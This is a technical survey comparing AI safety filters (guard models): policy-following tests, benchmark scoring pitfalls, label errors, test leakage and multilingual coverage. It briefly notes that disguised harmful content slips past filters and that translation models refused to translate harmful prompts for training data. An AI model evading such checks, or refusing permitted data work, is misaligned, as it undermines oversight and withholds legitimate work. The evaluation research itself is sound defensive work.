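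A filter can give the right verdict without following the policy if the policy matches what the filter learned in training. Ponak calls the extent of this problem an open question and notes that a filter may do well on a safety benchmark but fail when an operator's rules differ from those it learned in training. In ROOST's own tests, Shieldstral worked better with detailed, explicit policies than with brief ones.

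In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether models rely on learned habits instead of the written policy. They took conversations that broke a policy and removed from each policy only the rules that the conversation broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply custom policies, correctly changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first.

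When Li and colleagues removed all the rules, the models labelled almost everything safe, so they weren't ignoring the policy altogether. DynaGuard seems to have responded to the presence of a policy without basing its verdict on a particular rule. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict. Li and colleagues were presenting a competing filter, and they didn't run these tests on gpt-oss-safeguard, CoPE-B, Nemotron or Shieldstral.

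#### Exceptions are harder than rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard and other models on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies written for it. For each policy, the models had to list every rule that the conversation broke. The first policy has independent rules. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. The third has a similar structure but uses invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The table shows how often each model listed exactly the right rules.

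| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

This test is severe because the policies have 16 to 33 rules on average, a typical conversation breaks about six, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. An operator who needs only a safe or unsafe verdict would see fewer errors. Even so, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard has difficulty determining how the rules in a long policy affect one another.

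Checking one rule at a time recovers most of that loss, but the second set of policies would need about 29 checks per conversation instead of one. Someone also has to work out in advance which exceptions belong with which rule. Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled the exception's condition. In the eating-disorder chat, a filter might make the same mistake by allowing any message that mentions a dietitian.

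Some newer filters are trained to handle this problem. *SingGuard* describes training a model on the same content under different rules, with the correct label recalculated each time. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes similar training on records of AI agents' actions. It changes the permissions and exceptions, and uses policies of up to 100 rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the idea to images and tests whether a filter changes its verdict on a picture when the policy changes.

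### Bluesky's policy as instructions and as examples

An operator can also explain a policy by showing a model past decisions. In September 2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared the two approaches using posts from the social network Bluesky. Most of the models it tested were general-purpose and could read both text and images.

The researchers collected 4,000 posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as breaking its rules, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two researchers judged every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers judged 2.7% of the random posts and 34.6% of the unlabelled posts resembling labelled ones to be unsafe.

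The team divided the policy instructions into definitions of the labels, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions, totaling 3,014 words. As examples, they gave the models ten posts for each label and ten safe posts. Choosing the most typical posts for each label generally gave the best results. The table shows F1 on the random posts.

| Model | Full instructions | Typical examples |
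|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 60% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 52% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 | 41% | 42% |

Bluesky's own moderation system had an F1 of 22% on these posts. It flagged no safe posts but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones. The comparison may be unfair to Bluesky because its rules for human moderators aren't public. The researchers used rules from Hive, whose software applies some of the labels, and they may have interpreted the policy differently than the moderators do.

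The random sample contains only about 27 unsafe posts, so catching one more would raise recall by nearly four points. The one-point differences for Gemini and GPT are therefore meaningless. But examples made the open-weight models more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost of running the commercial ones, largely because the models had to process many extra images. An operator with a written policy has little reason to use examples instead, though examples could help an operator that has kept past decisions but never wrote down its rules.

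Detailed instructions worked better than short ones. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's advice to keep policies to 400 to 600 tokens, since Bluesky's full policy is several times longer. The studies used different models, so the best length may depend on the filter. The extra detail may also have helped because it spelled out what the policy allows, and a shorter policy could do that too.

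Shieldstral did badly under Bluesky's policy. It caught 96% of the unsafe random posts but flagged 34% of all random posts, for a precision of 7%. Its F1 was 13%, compared with 35% for the baseline, a general-purpose Mistral model. Training seems to have made Shieldstral flag too much, although Mistral designed it for one question at a time. An operator might get better results with a separate question for each Bluesky label and a higher threshold.

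Even a filter that follows the policy closely can't remove all disagreement about how to label content. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, another open-weight model, usually chose the same label. When they differed, two researchers judged which label was better, and the researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of these disagreements come from the policy's wording, which only its authors can change.

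### Who writes the policy

Most small platforms have no collection of tested policies to draw on, according to ROOST. It hosts "policy packs", policies that anyone can reuse, each written for a particular harm or filter. OpenAI has contributed a set on teen safety, and the Christchurch Call Foundation one on terrorist and violent extremist content. The packs differ in structure, so an operator has to check that a pack works with its filter. Zentropi also publishes seven sample policies for CoPE-B.

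#### The case for participation

The Columbia Convening called for giving affected communities influence over safety decisions. Policy-adaptive filters make this easier, because a community group can contribute a page of rules instead of thousands of labelled examples.

Ponak argues that filters work better when the people who write the definitions understand the communities the filters are meant to protect. He offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible. Members of a minority group are more likely than outsiders to recognise coded insults, and they know which offensive words the group uses about itself without malice. The commercial services examined in *Lost in Moderation* both missed coded hate speech and flagged harmless mentions of minority groups.

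Community participation has limits. Much of what a community knows, such as when a slur is acceptable, would enter the policy as exceptions, and gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions poorly when it had to read a whole policy. A filter like CoPE-B may also be less reliable for groups that write in other languages. The operator still decides whether to adopt the rules a community proposes.

#### The burden on small operators

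The strongest objection to policy-adaptive filters is that many operators lack the skill or time to write a good policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe their drafting process as time-consuming, even with automated labelling. Zentropi warns that policies tuned for the CoPE-A filter may need new wording for CoPE-B. Its drafting tool also relies on examples that the operator has already labelled. A volunteer who runs a small forum lacks the engineers that large organisations have for such work. For instance, Wikimedia Phabricator, a public record of software development for Wikipedia and related projects, shows staff writing code to run CoPE-B.

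For a general-purpose chatbot with ordinary users, a fixed list may therefore be the better choice. Nemotron applies its built-in categories when it receives no custom policy, so an operator can start with those and write its own rules once it knows where the categories fail.

An operator that starts from a policy pack can use two checks from the research. First, it can have a language model reword the policy, run the filter with both versions on a few hundred real messages, and read any that get different verdicts. These messages show where the wording is unclear. Second, it can delete a rule and see whether the filter stops flagging messages that broke only that rule. If the filter keeps flagging them, rewriting the policy may not be enough, and the operator should try another filter.

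## How filters are tested and why their scores disagree

Developers test a filter by running it on texts labelled by people or AI models and counting how often its decisions match the labels. Most scores for English text come from a small group of public test sets. Developers still disagree about which filter is best because they choose different test sets, thresholds and ways of counting.

### The common English test sets

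The first six rows of the table cover the answers that Lenin and colleagues used to test HaloGuard 2.0. The last row covers the user requests that Mistral used in *Shieldstral*.

| Test set | What it contains | Items | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Models' answers to requests for harmful help | 400 | 50.0% |
| SafeRLHF | Questions and answers with human safety labels | 5,978 | 55.2% |
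| BeaverTails | Questions and answers with human labels in 14 harm categories | 3,021 | 57.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Exchanges labelled with NVIDIA's categories | 813 | 48.5% |
| WildGuardTest | Ordinary exchanges and attempts to trick a model | 1,689 | 16.7% |
| XSTest | Answers to requests that sound dangerous but are mostly safe | 446 | 17.5% |
| ToxicChat | Real users' requests to a chatbot | 2,853 | Not reported |

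Several test sets have separate labels for requests and answers, and one can be much harder to classify than the other. On WildGuardTest, the smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0 has an F1 of 95.9% for requests, while HaloGuard 2.0, which has the same number of parameters, has an F1 of 71.9% for answers. A WildGuardTest score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says which task it measures.

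The share of harmful items matters too, because it affects F1 even when a filter's error rates stay the same. HaloGuard 2.0 flags 5.4% of safe answers and misses 6.4% of harmful ones on XSTest, while on Aegis 2.0 it flags 27.0% and misses 7.9%. Yet its F1 scores are close, at 85.4% on XSTest and 83.5% on Aegis 2.0. Safe answers outnumber harmful ones by almost five to one in XSTest, so a 5.4% false-positive rate produces about 20 false flags alongside 73 correct ones. If half of the XSTest answers were harmful, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 94%.

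### What an average hides

HaloGuard 2.0 has the highest average F1 across the six sets of answers in Lenin and colleagues' comparison, at 83.63%. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard-Gen both average 83.57%. On individual sets, HaloGuard 2.0 sometimes scores much higher than Qwen3Guard-Gen and sometimes much lower.

| Test set | HaloGuard 2.0 | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | Difference |
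|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 96.4% | 87.2% | +9.2 |
| SafeRLHF | 81.7% | 70.5% | +11.2 |
| BeaverTails | 83.0% | 86.6% | −3.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.5% | 86.1% | −2.6 |
| XSTest | 85.4% | 92.1% | −6.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 71.9% | 78.9% | −7.0 |

HaloGuard 2.0 scores highest on two test sets and trails the best filter on each of four others by 3.6 to 9.3 points.

The ranking depends on which sets go into the average and how they are weighted. Qwen3Guard-Gen would lead by 1.7 points without HarmBench, or by 2.1 without SafeRLHF. If each set were weighted by its number of answers, HaloGuard 2.0 would lead by about 3.5 points, because SafeRLHF supplies nearly half of the answers. No operator's traffic is a mixture of these six sets, so none of these averages is the correct one.

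The average also doesn't show how often a filter makes each type of error. HaloGuard 2.0 misses 7.0% of harmful answers in HarmBench and 30.1% in WildGuardTest. The WildGuardTest figure is about 85 out of only 282 harmful answers, so its margin of error is about five percentage points either way. An operator worried about missed harm would learn more from these two rates than from the average.

### Wrong labels and different policies

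Some apparent errors are faults in the test. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 benchmark errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 and judged 66.6% to be real mistakes. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to policy disagreements. The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes.

In a policy disagreement, the filter and the test apply different rules. Under HaloGuard's rules, for example, a merely rude answer counts as safe, but a test of toxic language would label it harmful.

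The developers' earlier report, *HaloGuard 1.0*, describes a review of 1,420 errors on requests, 51.5% of which were due to wrong labels. Wrong labels accounted for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false positives. One benchmark had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. Correcting such labels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 from 90.9% to 95.3%.

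The developers call the corrected results conservative, but they checked only the cases where the filter disagreed with the benchmark. If a benchmark wrongly labels a joke as harmful, a filter that flags the joke is scored as correct, and the developers would never find the error. A fair correction would also recheck a random sample of the verdicts that matched. The developers also judged the labels by their own policy, which favours a filter trained on that policy.

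*GLiGuard* (2026) reports label errors of the opposite kind. A notable share of its filter's false positives were texts that arguably deserved a flag, though again the developers were reviewing their own filter's mistakes.

More independent evidence comes from Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They collected 32,460 items from nine datasets and had three AI models from different companies relabel them using one list of 15 harm categories. The models agreed completely on 20,133 items, and people decided the other 12,327, or 38%. That is a high rate of disagreement for models working from the same definitions, although many of the disputes may have been about the category rather than whether the item was safe.

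Different definitions of harm add to the problem. *PolyGuard* (2025) used GPT-4o to label two test sets twice, once with Llama Guard 3's prompt and once with Aegis's, because the instructions affect the labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked several benchmarks against a single policy based on MLCommons' and OpenAI's definitions. It changed some labels but stressed that the originals weren't necessarily wrong, because each dataset had its own definition of harm.

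Ambiguous cases can change a ranking. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines automated judges that score small language models' answers to HarmBench requests. The judges directly contradicted each other in only 4% of cases. In another 21%, one labeled an answer ambiguous and the other labeled it safe or unsafe. Those borderline cases moved models several places up or down the ranking.

### Scoring choices that change the result

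#### Thresholds

A developer can raise a filter's average score by choosing the best threshold separately for each test set. Lenin and colleagues found that this added about three points to F1, and they instead used a single rule for all six sets. An operator has to do the same, because live messages don't arrive sorted by benchmark. Seven other filters in their comparison score within three points of HaloGuard 2.0, so choosing thresholds differently could reorder the top of the table.

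#### The "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard's third label forces testers to make another choice. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 safe messages, and the filter gives these labels:

| | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful messages | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 safe messages | 5 | 20 | 75 |

In strict mode, where "controversial" counts as unsafe, the filter catches 90 harmful messages and wrongly flags 25 safe ones, for an F1 of 84%. In loose mode, it catches 70 and wrongly flags 5, for an F1 of 80%. If people had labelled more of the borderline messages as safe, loose mode could have scored higher than strict mode, as it did in Liu and colleagues' test on harmful requests.

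Lenin and colleagues used strict-mode scores for Qwen3Guard. In *Shieldstral*, Mistral averaged the scores from the filter's two modes, which no operator could reproduce because an operator has to choose one mode.

#### Copied scores

Developers often copy rivals' scores from earlier reports because running every filter again is expensive. For HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues took rivals' scores from the reports on Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral. They tested HaloGuard 2.0 on 5,978 SafeRLHF items, while Mistral used 2,000, so its lead over Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard on that set is based on results from different samples.

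Copied scores are often close to those from a new test, but not always. On one multilingual test, the scores for four of five filters each differed by no more than two points between reports, but ShieldGemma 9B scored 46.8% in one report and 31.8% in another. A single report can also contain two different figures to copy. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the larger model a false-positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7% in one table, and 3.5% and 9.6% in another, with the same F1 in both.

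### Test data that leaks into training

A filter can also score well because its developers trained it on the test items. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used detector of prompt injection, had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data, but an F1 of zero on 200 examples from another source. *GuardNet* presents this as evidence of memorisation. The change of task may also explain the drop, because the second set contains harmful requests, which a detector of hidden instructions would not be expected to flag.

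A larger comparison has a similar weakness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts but 33.8% of 145 new prompts that the researchers wrote. They deliberately made the new prompts harder to recognise as harmful, so the lower score could be due to that difficulty, to public prompts having leaked into the filter's training data, or to both. A better test would use public and new prompts of similar difficulty.

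Mo and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They trained several filters on part of their relabelled collection, then tested them on other items from the same seven sources and on two datasets left out of training, ToxicChat and an OpenAI moderation dataset. The table shows F1 for detecting harmful items.

| Filter | As released, seven sources | After training, same seven sources | After training, two new sources |
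|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.9% | 90.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.2% | 91.3% | 36.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.6% | 90.9% | 65.6% |

Training brought the three filters within one point of each other, which suggests that much of the original gap came from how well each filter's earlier training matched the test's labels and style. Scores fell sharply on the new sources, although the labels followed the same definitions. Part of the drop is probably due to a smaller share of harmful items, which lowers F1. Qwen3Guard was still 81.5% accurate on those sources, but an operator who saw only that figure would not know how poorly it detected harm.

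A developer can also use a benchmark to improve a filter's score on it without training on its items. HaloGuard 2.0's corrective data, for example, targets mistakes the filter made on these six sets, and competing filters may not have been trained on similarly targeted data.

Filters also miss more harmful content when someone deliberately disguises it, as Wu and colleagues found across 18 guard models.

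### Safe requests that sound dangerous

XSTest was designed to expose filters that react to words instead of meaning, using prompts such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The filter in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* wrongly flags 4.0% of XSTest's safe prompts.

Another set, NotInject, contains harmless prompts with words that often appear in prompt injections. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares how often filters flag these prompts as the number of such words rises.

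| Filter | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% |

The increase suggests that the first three filters treat the words themselves as evidence. The counts are small, though, and Qwen3Guard's 3.5% is four prompts. Qwen3Guard also flagged about a fifth of the harmless prompts in *Exstill*, so a filter that does well on one kind of safe request may not do well on another.

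ShieldGemma's perfect score is weak evidence that it works, because a filter that never flagged anything would get the same score. In *Safety-Flag*, ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2% of harmful items. Wu and colleagues found instead that it flagged too much safe content. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter version blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions and only 1.3% of safe ones.

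Some of this conflict comes from testing filters on harms they don't cover. *Safety-Flag* attributes many of ShieldGemma's misses on BeaverTails to harms outside the filter's four categories. Researchers may also have given ShieldGemma different policies or combined its scores differently. The same medical study found that Llama Guard 3 1B blocked more than 98% of harmful questions, yet that filter had an F1 of only 25.2% in Mo and colleagues' tests. An operator who read only one of these studies would badly misjudge what the filter can do.

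The medical study also shows why an operator in a specialised field needs its own test. Llama Guard blocked 6.4% of safe clinical questions, which could be unacceptable in a tool for nurses. OpenAI's hosted moderation service blocked almost no safe questions but caught only 46% of the harmful ones.

### Results on real traffic

Few studies test filters on an unselected sample of real messages, although such samples most closely match an operator's own traffic. *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish filter, cites one comparison that does. In it, 77.7% of Bielik Guard's flags were correct, compared with 31.6% for another Polish filter and 11.4% for the smallest Qwen3Guard-Gen. Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of messages, so in 10,000 messages it would raise about 283 flags, of which about 220 would be correct.

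*Baszta* warns against applying this ranking to other tests. In one of its test sets, 43.7% of the items are harmful, and in another, all of them are. A filter that flags many kinds of content does well on such sets because there is little safe text to flag by mistake. The real-traffic comparison is also limited, because precision doesn't show how much harmful content each filter missed, and some of Qwen3Guard's false positives may be correct under its own broader list of harms.

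The Bluesky experiment in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* also used a random sample, and only 7% of Shieldstral's flags were correct. The test method may partly explain this low figure. The researchers gave Shieldstral the full policy, asked it ten questions about each post, one for each harm label, and counted the post as harmful if any score reached the default threshold of 0.5. If each question wrongly flagged 4% of safe posts and the errors were independent, the ten together would flag about a third of safe posts, so a threshold chosen for one question can be far too low for ten.

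### Testing whether a filter follows the policy

All these tests measure whether a filter recognises harm. A policy-adaptive filter must also be tested on whether it follows the policy it is given. Ponak notes that people easily confuse these two abilities, and that evaluations of the same model can lead to different conclusions depending on which one they measure.

Suppose a tester has 100 questions about medicine doses and two policies, one that forbids medical advice and one that allows it. A filter that flags every such question regardless of the policy would get a perfect score if tested only under the first policy. Tested under both, it would still get half of the verdicts right. A tester should therefore count a question as passed only if the filter is right under both policies, which would give this filter a score of zero.

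Existing benchmarks are hard to convert into tests of whether a filter follows a written policy. HarmBench and WildGuardTest come without written policies, so Li and colleagues gave each item a list of four to ten rules. For harmful items, the list always included the rule that the item broke, so a filter that ignored the rules and relied on its training could still do well. In a separate experiment, they removed the broken rule and checked whether the verdict changed, which gives better evidence of whether a filter follows the rules.

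A full test of obedience would need several kinds of material:

- The same text should appear under policies that forbid it and policies that allow it.
- Some policies should forbid things that are normally harmless, such as calorie counts, and others should allow things that filters usually flag.
- Exceptions and unfamiliar concepts need separate scores, as in the *SafePyramid* benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, because a filter can handle single rules well and still fail on these.
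- Rewording a policy or changing the order of its rules should leave the verdict unchanged.
- The filter should identify the broken rule where its output allows this. GuardSet-X, one of the sets Li and colleagues used, makes this easy to check because exactly one rule determines the label of each item.

Shieldstral's adaptability test covers only part of this list, since it includes new categories but no texts whose correct verdict reverses when the policy changes. Scores also vary between tests of how well a filter follows a given policy. The 4-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* is 89.3% accurate on one and 71.8% accurate on another.

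### What a standard evaluation would report

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, states that there is no common standard for evaluating guard models. The disagreements above suggest what one should require developers to publish:

- the exact items and labels, and whether the filter judged requests or answers
- recall and the false-positive rate on each set, with the number of harmful and safe items
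- the threshold, how the developer chose it, and how any middle label was counted
- any overlap between the training data and the test, with separate results for sources the filter hadn't seen
- results on safe requests that sound dangerous and on a random sample of real traffic
- how well the filter's confidence matches its accuracy
- response time and the hardware used

Some operators use a filter's confidence to decide which cases to send to human reviewers. A filter that is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time will lead them to send too few. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For every public guard model tested, this gap exceeded 30 percentage points on at least one format the model hadn't been trained on.

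#### Attempts so far

The largest academic effort is GuardBench, whose leaderboard includes more than 30,000 English prompts and 33,000 exchanges. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built it from 40 datasets, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. IBM's filters held six of the top ten places at the time. The tests are independent of the filters' developers, but the leaderboard shows only F1, which doesn't show whether a filter flags too much or too little.

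*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 filters on 79,331 samples and treats recall as the critical measure. However, a filter could get a perfect recall score by flagging everything. In *Safety-Flag*, the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 8B missed only 8% of harmful items but flagged 85% of safe ones.

Some industry projects fill other gaps. *CircleGuardBench* also measures false positives and response time. Artificial Analysis ran filters on three open datasets in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes filters itself, and described the work as exploratory. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* describes a registry whose software treats two scores as comparable only if they come from the same dataset version and test conditions. This rule would prevent many problems with copied scores.

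*Safety-Flag* meets more of the requirements than the others. It tests every model on the same items, half of them harmful, with about 200 from each of seven test sets. It reports misses and false positives separately and publishes the verdicts, so other researchers can check the results without running the models again. But it covers only single messages in English and includes no real traffic.

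MLCommons designed its list of hazards to test chatbots. ROOST wants to host open comparisons of filters. These comparisons would need a shared vocabulary, which Ponak describes as early work.

#### Choosing a filter from the error rates

Even a complete evaluation wouldn't identify one best filter, because operators differ in how much each kind of error costs them. *Safety-Flag* gives a formula for comparing the options:

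R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here R is the expected loss per message, π is the share of messages that are harmful, FA is the false-positive rate and Miss is the share of harmful messages the filter misses. λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive.

The better choice between two general-purpose models from *Safety-Flag* depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false positive. Qwen2.5-32B flags 18.6% of safe items and misses 8.7% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flags 9.8% and misses 54.1%. Suppose 2% of an operator's messages are harmful. Qwen then misclassifies 0.98 × 0.186 + 0.02 × 0.087 = 18.4% of all messages, and OLMo misclassifies 10.7%. If both errors are equally bad, OLMo is the better choice even though it misses more than half of the harmful messages. Qwen becomes better only when a miss is more than about 9.5 times as bad as a false positive. An operator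 of a crisis-support service might well consider a miss far worse than that, while a forum that filters mild insults might not.

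## Coverage of languages and dialects

Operators who choose a filter by its error rates need rates for the languages their users write in. Most published rates are for English, and 13 of the 20 tools in the 2024 inventory worked only in English. Developers of many newer filters claim to support a certain number of languages, but they count them in different ways.

### What "supports 119 languages" can mean

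A claim that a filter supports a language can mean that its base model reads the language, that the developers trained the filter on examples in it, or that they tested the filter in it. Qwen3Guard's figure of 119 languages and dialects describes its base model, the general-purpose Qwen3, for which the Qwen team gives the same number.

Qwen3Guard's safety training covers far fewer languages than the 119 the model supports. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Chinese and English make up nearly half of the 1.19 million training samples, and eleven other named languages make up most of the rest. The remaining languages share 5.6%, or about 67,000 samples. The team translated its data into only 15 additional languages, so many of the 119 probably have few safety examples or none.

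According to *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety filters for Polish, Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Its performance can be poor even in these languages. In tests reported in *PolyGuard*, it caught 11.5% of toxic Thai tweets. It also caught only 40% of toxic texts in an English set, partly because its categories don't cover ordinary insults.

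PolyGuard's claim of language coverage is the best supported, because its developers trained and tested the filter in the same 17 languages. However, most of the training data and all of the test data come from one English dataset, WildGuardMix.

Results for individual languages are more informative than these totals. *OpenGuardrails* includes F1 scores on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that native speakers adapted from English.

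| Filter | English | Chinese | Spanish | Indonesian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 47.4% | 48.3% | 50.7% | 46.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9% | 80.6% | 80.3% | 41.5% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B, strict mode | 90.2% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 68.2% | 75.7% |

WildGuard, which the 2024 inventory lists as English-only, works fairly well in Chinese and Spanish but very poorly in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 has about the same low scores in every language, including three that aren't on its list of supported languages, so the low scores have more to do with its policy than with language. The amount of training data doesn't predict the results either. Qwen3Guard was trained on almost twice as much Indonesian as Spanish, yet it scores 17 points lower in Indonesian.

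### How developers make multilingual data

#### Machine translation

Most multilingual safety data is translated from English. For PolyGuard, the developers translated WildGuardMix with two open models and copied the English labels to the translations. This produced 1.47 million of the 1.91 million training samples, and the rest came from real conversations. The developers used GPT-4o to translate the test set.

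Annotators checked 50 samples in each language. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, and their majority label for a translation nearly always matched their majority label for the English original. Individual annotators agreed much less, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Translation therefore preserved the labels fairly well, but many of them were debatable before translation.

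Even perfectly translated data reflects only what English speakers might ask. The most common harms in the translated data were non-violent crimes and hate, while in the real multilingual conversations they were sex crimes and sexual content.

Translation also introduces errors of its own, and *HaloGuard 1.0* documents several:

- Translators turned slang and fragments into polished prose, so the developers had to tell the model to name the tone of each prompt first and then keep it.
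- Models refused to translate some harmful prompts. This typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in a language and left the data too harmless.
- One provider's model got stuck repeating words in more than 27% of its Yoruba output.
- An AI checker rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review found accurate. The developers switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so the languages with the weakest translations also got the least checking.

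When only harmful prompts are translated, a filter can learn to treat a writing system itself as a sign of danger, as HaloGuard's early version did. Too many safe translations can also make a filter miss harmful prompts. This happened in English with another build, where safe translations made up about two-thirds of the data.

#### Native writing and cultural adaptation

Data from native speakers contains the slang and spelling that real users produce, but it takes many people to collect. For *Bielik Guard*, more than 1,500 volunteers gave over 60,000 ratings to 6,885 Polish texts. The developers trained the filter on the share of raters who chose each label, so a text that 66% of its raters called hateful counts as less certain than one that all of them did. The dataset is still small, with only 311 texts about crime.

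Cultural adaptation falls between translation and native writing. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a pipeline that turned an English dataset from NVIDIA into 386,661 culturally adapted samples in nine languages. The pipeline kept the English dataset's harm categories, so it can make the examples more local but can't add kinds of harm missing from the English list.

Adapting a dataset also requires choosing whose culture to follow. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic dataset whose makers adapted Chinese prompts by replacing local references with Arabic ones. Some of the prompts are offensive in one Arab country but acceptable in another. The paper also notes that Arabic speakers may refer indirectly to mental health, religion or honour, which a filter trained on translated English could easily miss.

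### Scores on PolyGuardPrompts

PolyGuardPrompts, the test set that accompanies PolyGuard, is the most widely used multilingual test of guard models. The part that tests how filters classify answers contains 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, and 16.6% of the answers are harmful. Lenin and colleagues collected scores for many filters and added scores for their own filter, HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0.

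The table compares these scores with the average over the six English sets described earlier and with the score on WildGuardTest alone, which is the English source of PolyGuardPrompts.

| Filter | Six English sets | WildGuardTest | PolyGuardPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 68.9% | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 81.4% | 75.4% | 63.5% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 72.9% | 77.9% | 74.1% |
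| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 83.6% | 78.9% | 77.6% |
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly 0.8B | Not reported | Not reported | 83.1% |

WildGuardTest is a fairer English baseline for the last column than the six English sets in the first, because it contains nearly the same conversations as the multilingual test. On this comparison, Qwen3Guard loses only about one point outside English, PolyGuard four and WildGuard 12, while Llama Guard 4 loses 13. The six English sets have different questions and mostly a much larger share of harmful answers, which raises F1. Subtracting the last column from the first would wrongly suggest that Qwen3Guard loses six points and PolyGuard gains one.

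*HaloGuard 1.0* mistakenly describes false-positive rates of 22.5% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean and 22.9% for Arabic as several times the English rate of 4.3%. The 4.3% comes from a different set of benchmarks. In the same table as the other figures, the English rate is 22.1%, so the filter flags too much harmless content in all these languages, including English.

HaloGuard 2.0-Poly scored 64.9% when its developers trained it on PolyGuard's data alone. The other 18 points came from corrective data that they based on its mistakes on the test, PolyGuardPrompts. Rival filters didn't have this advantage. The training data contains none of the test's conversations, but the gain could still be smaller on unfamiliar text.

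Its scores for individual languages vary widely:

| Language group | F1 in each language |
|---|---|
| Germanic | English 87.1%, Swedish 86.2%, German 85.3%, Dutch 85.2% |
| Romance | Spanish 88.4%, Italian 86.6%, French 86.0%, Portuguese 85.9% |
| Slavic | Polish 85.9%, Russian 83.3%, Czech 82.1% |
| East Asian | Chinese 83.5%, Japanese 83.4%, Korean 82.5% |
| Others | Arabic 82.7%, Thai 73.9%, Hindi 64.2% |

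The filter's average score in languages other than English is 82.8%, about four points below its English score on the same test. Most of its weakness in Hindi is not visible in that average. Of roughly 284 harmful Hindi answers, the filter misses about 63, compared with 13 in English. It also wrongly flags about 182 safe Hindi answers, compared with 67 in English.

The filter may also be less reliable at stopping an answer at the right moment. PolyGuard's data has labels only for whole answers, so every harmful answer counts as harmful from the first word. The first English version of HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on similar data and learned to judge the request instead of the answer.

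### One threshold, unequal errors

A filter can give higher scores in one language than in another, even when the text is equally harmless. Suppose that in each language, the scores of safe messages and of harmful messages each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In English, safe messages average −2 and harmful ones +2. In a second language, safe messages average −0.5 and harmful ones +2.5. The operator flags every message that scores above 0.

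| | English, threshold 0 | Second language, threshold 0 | Second language, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe messages flagged | 2.3% | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Harmful messages missed | 2.3% | 0.6% | 6.7% |

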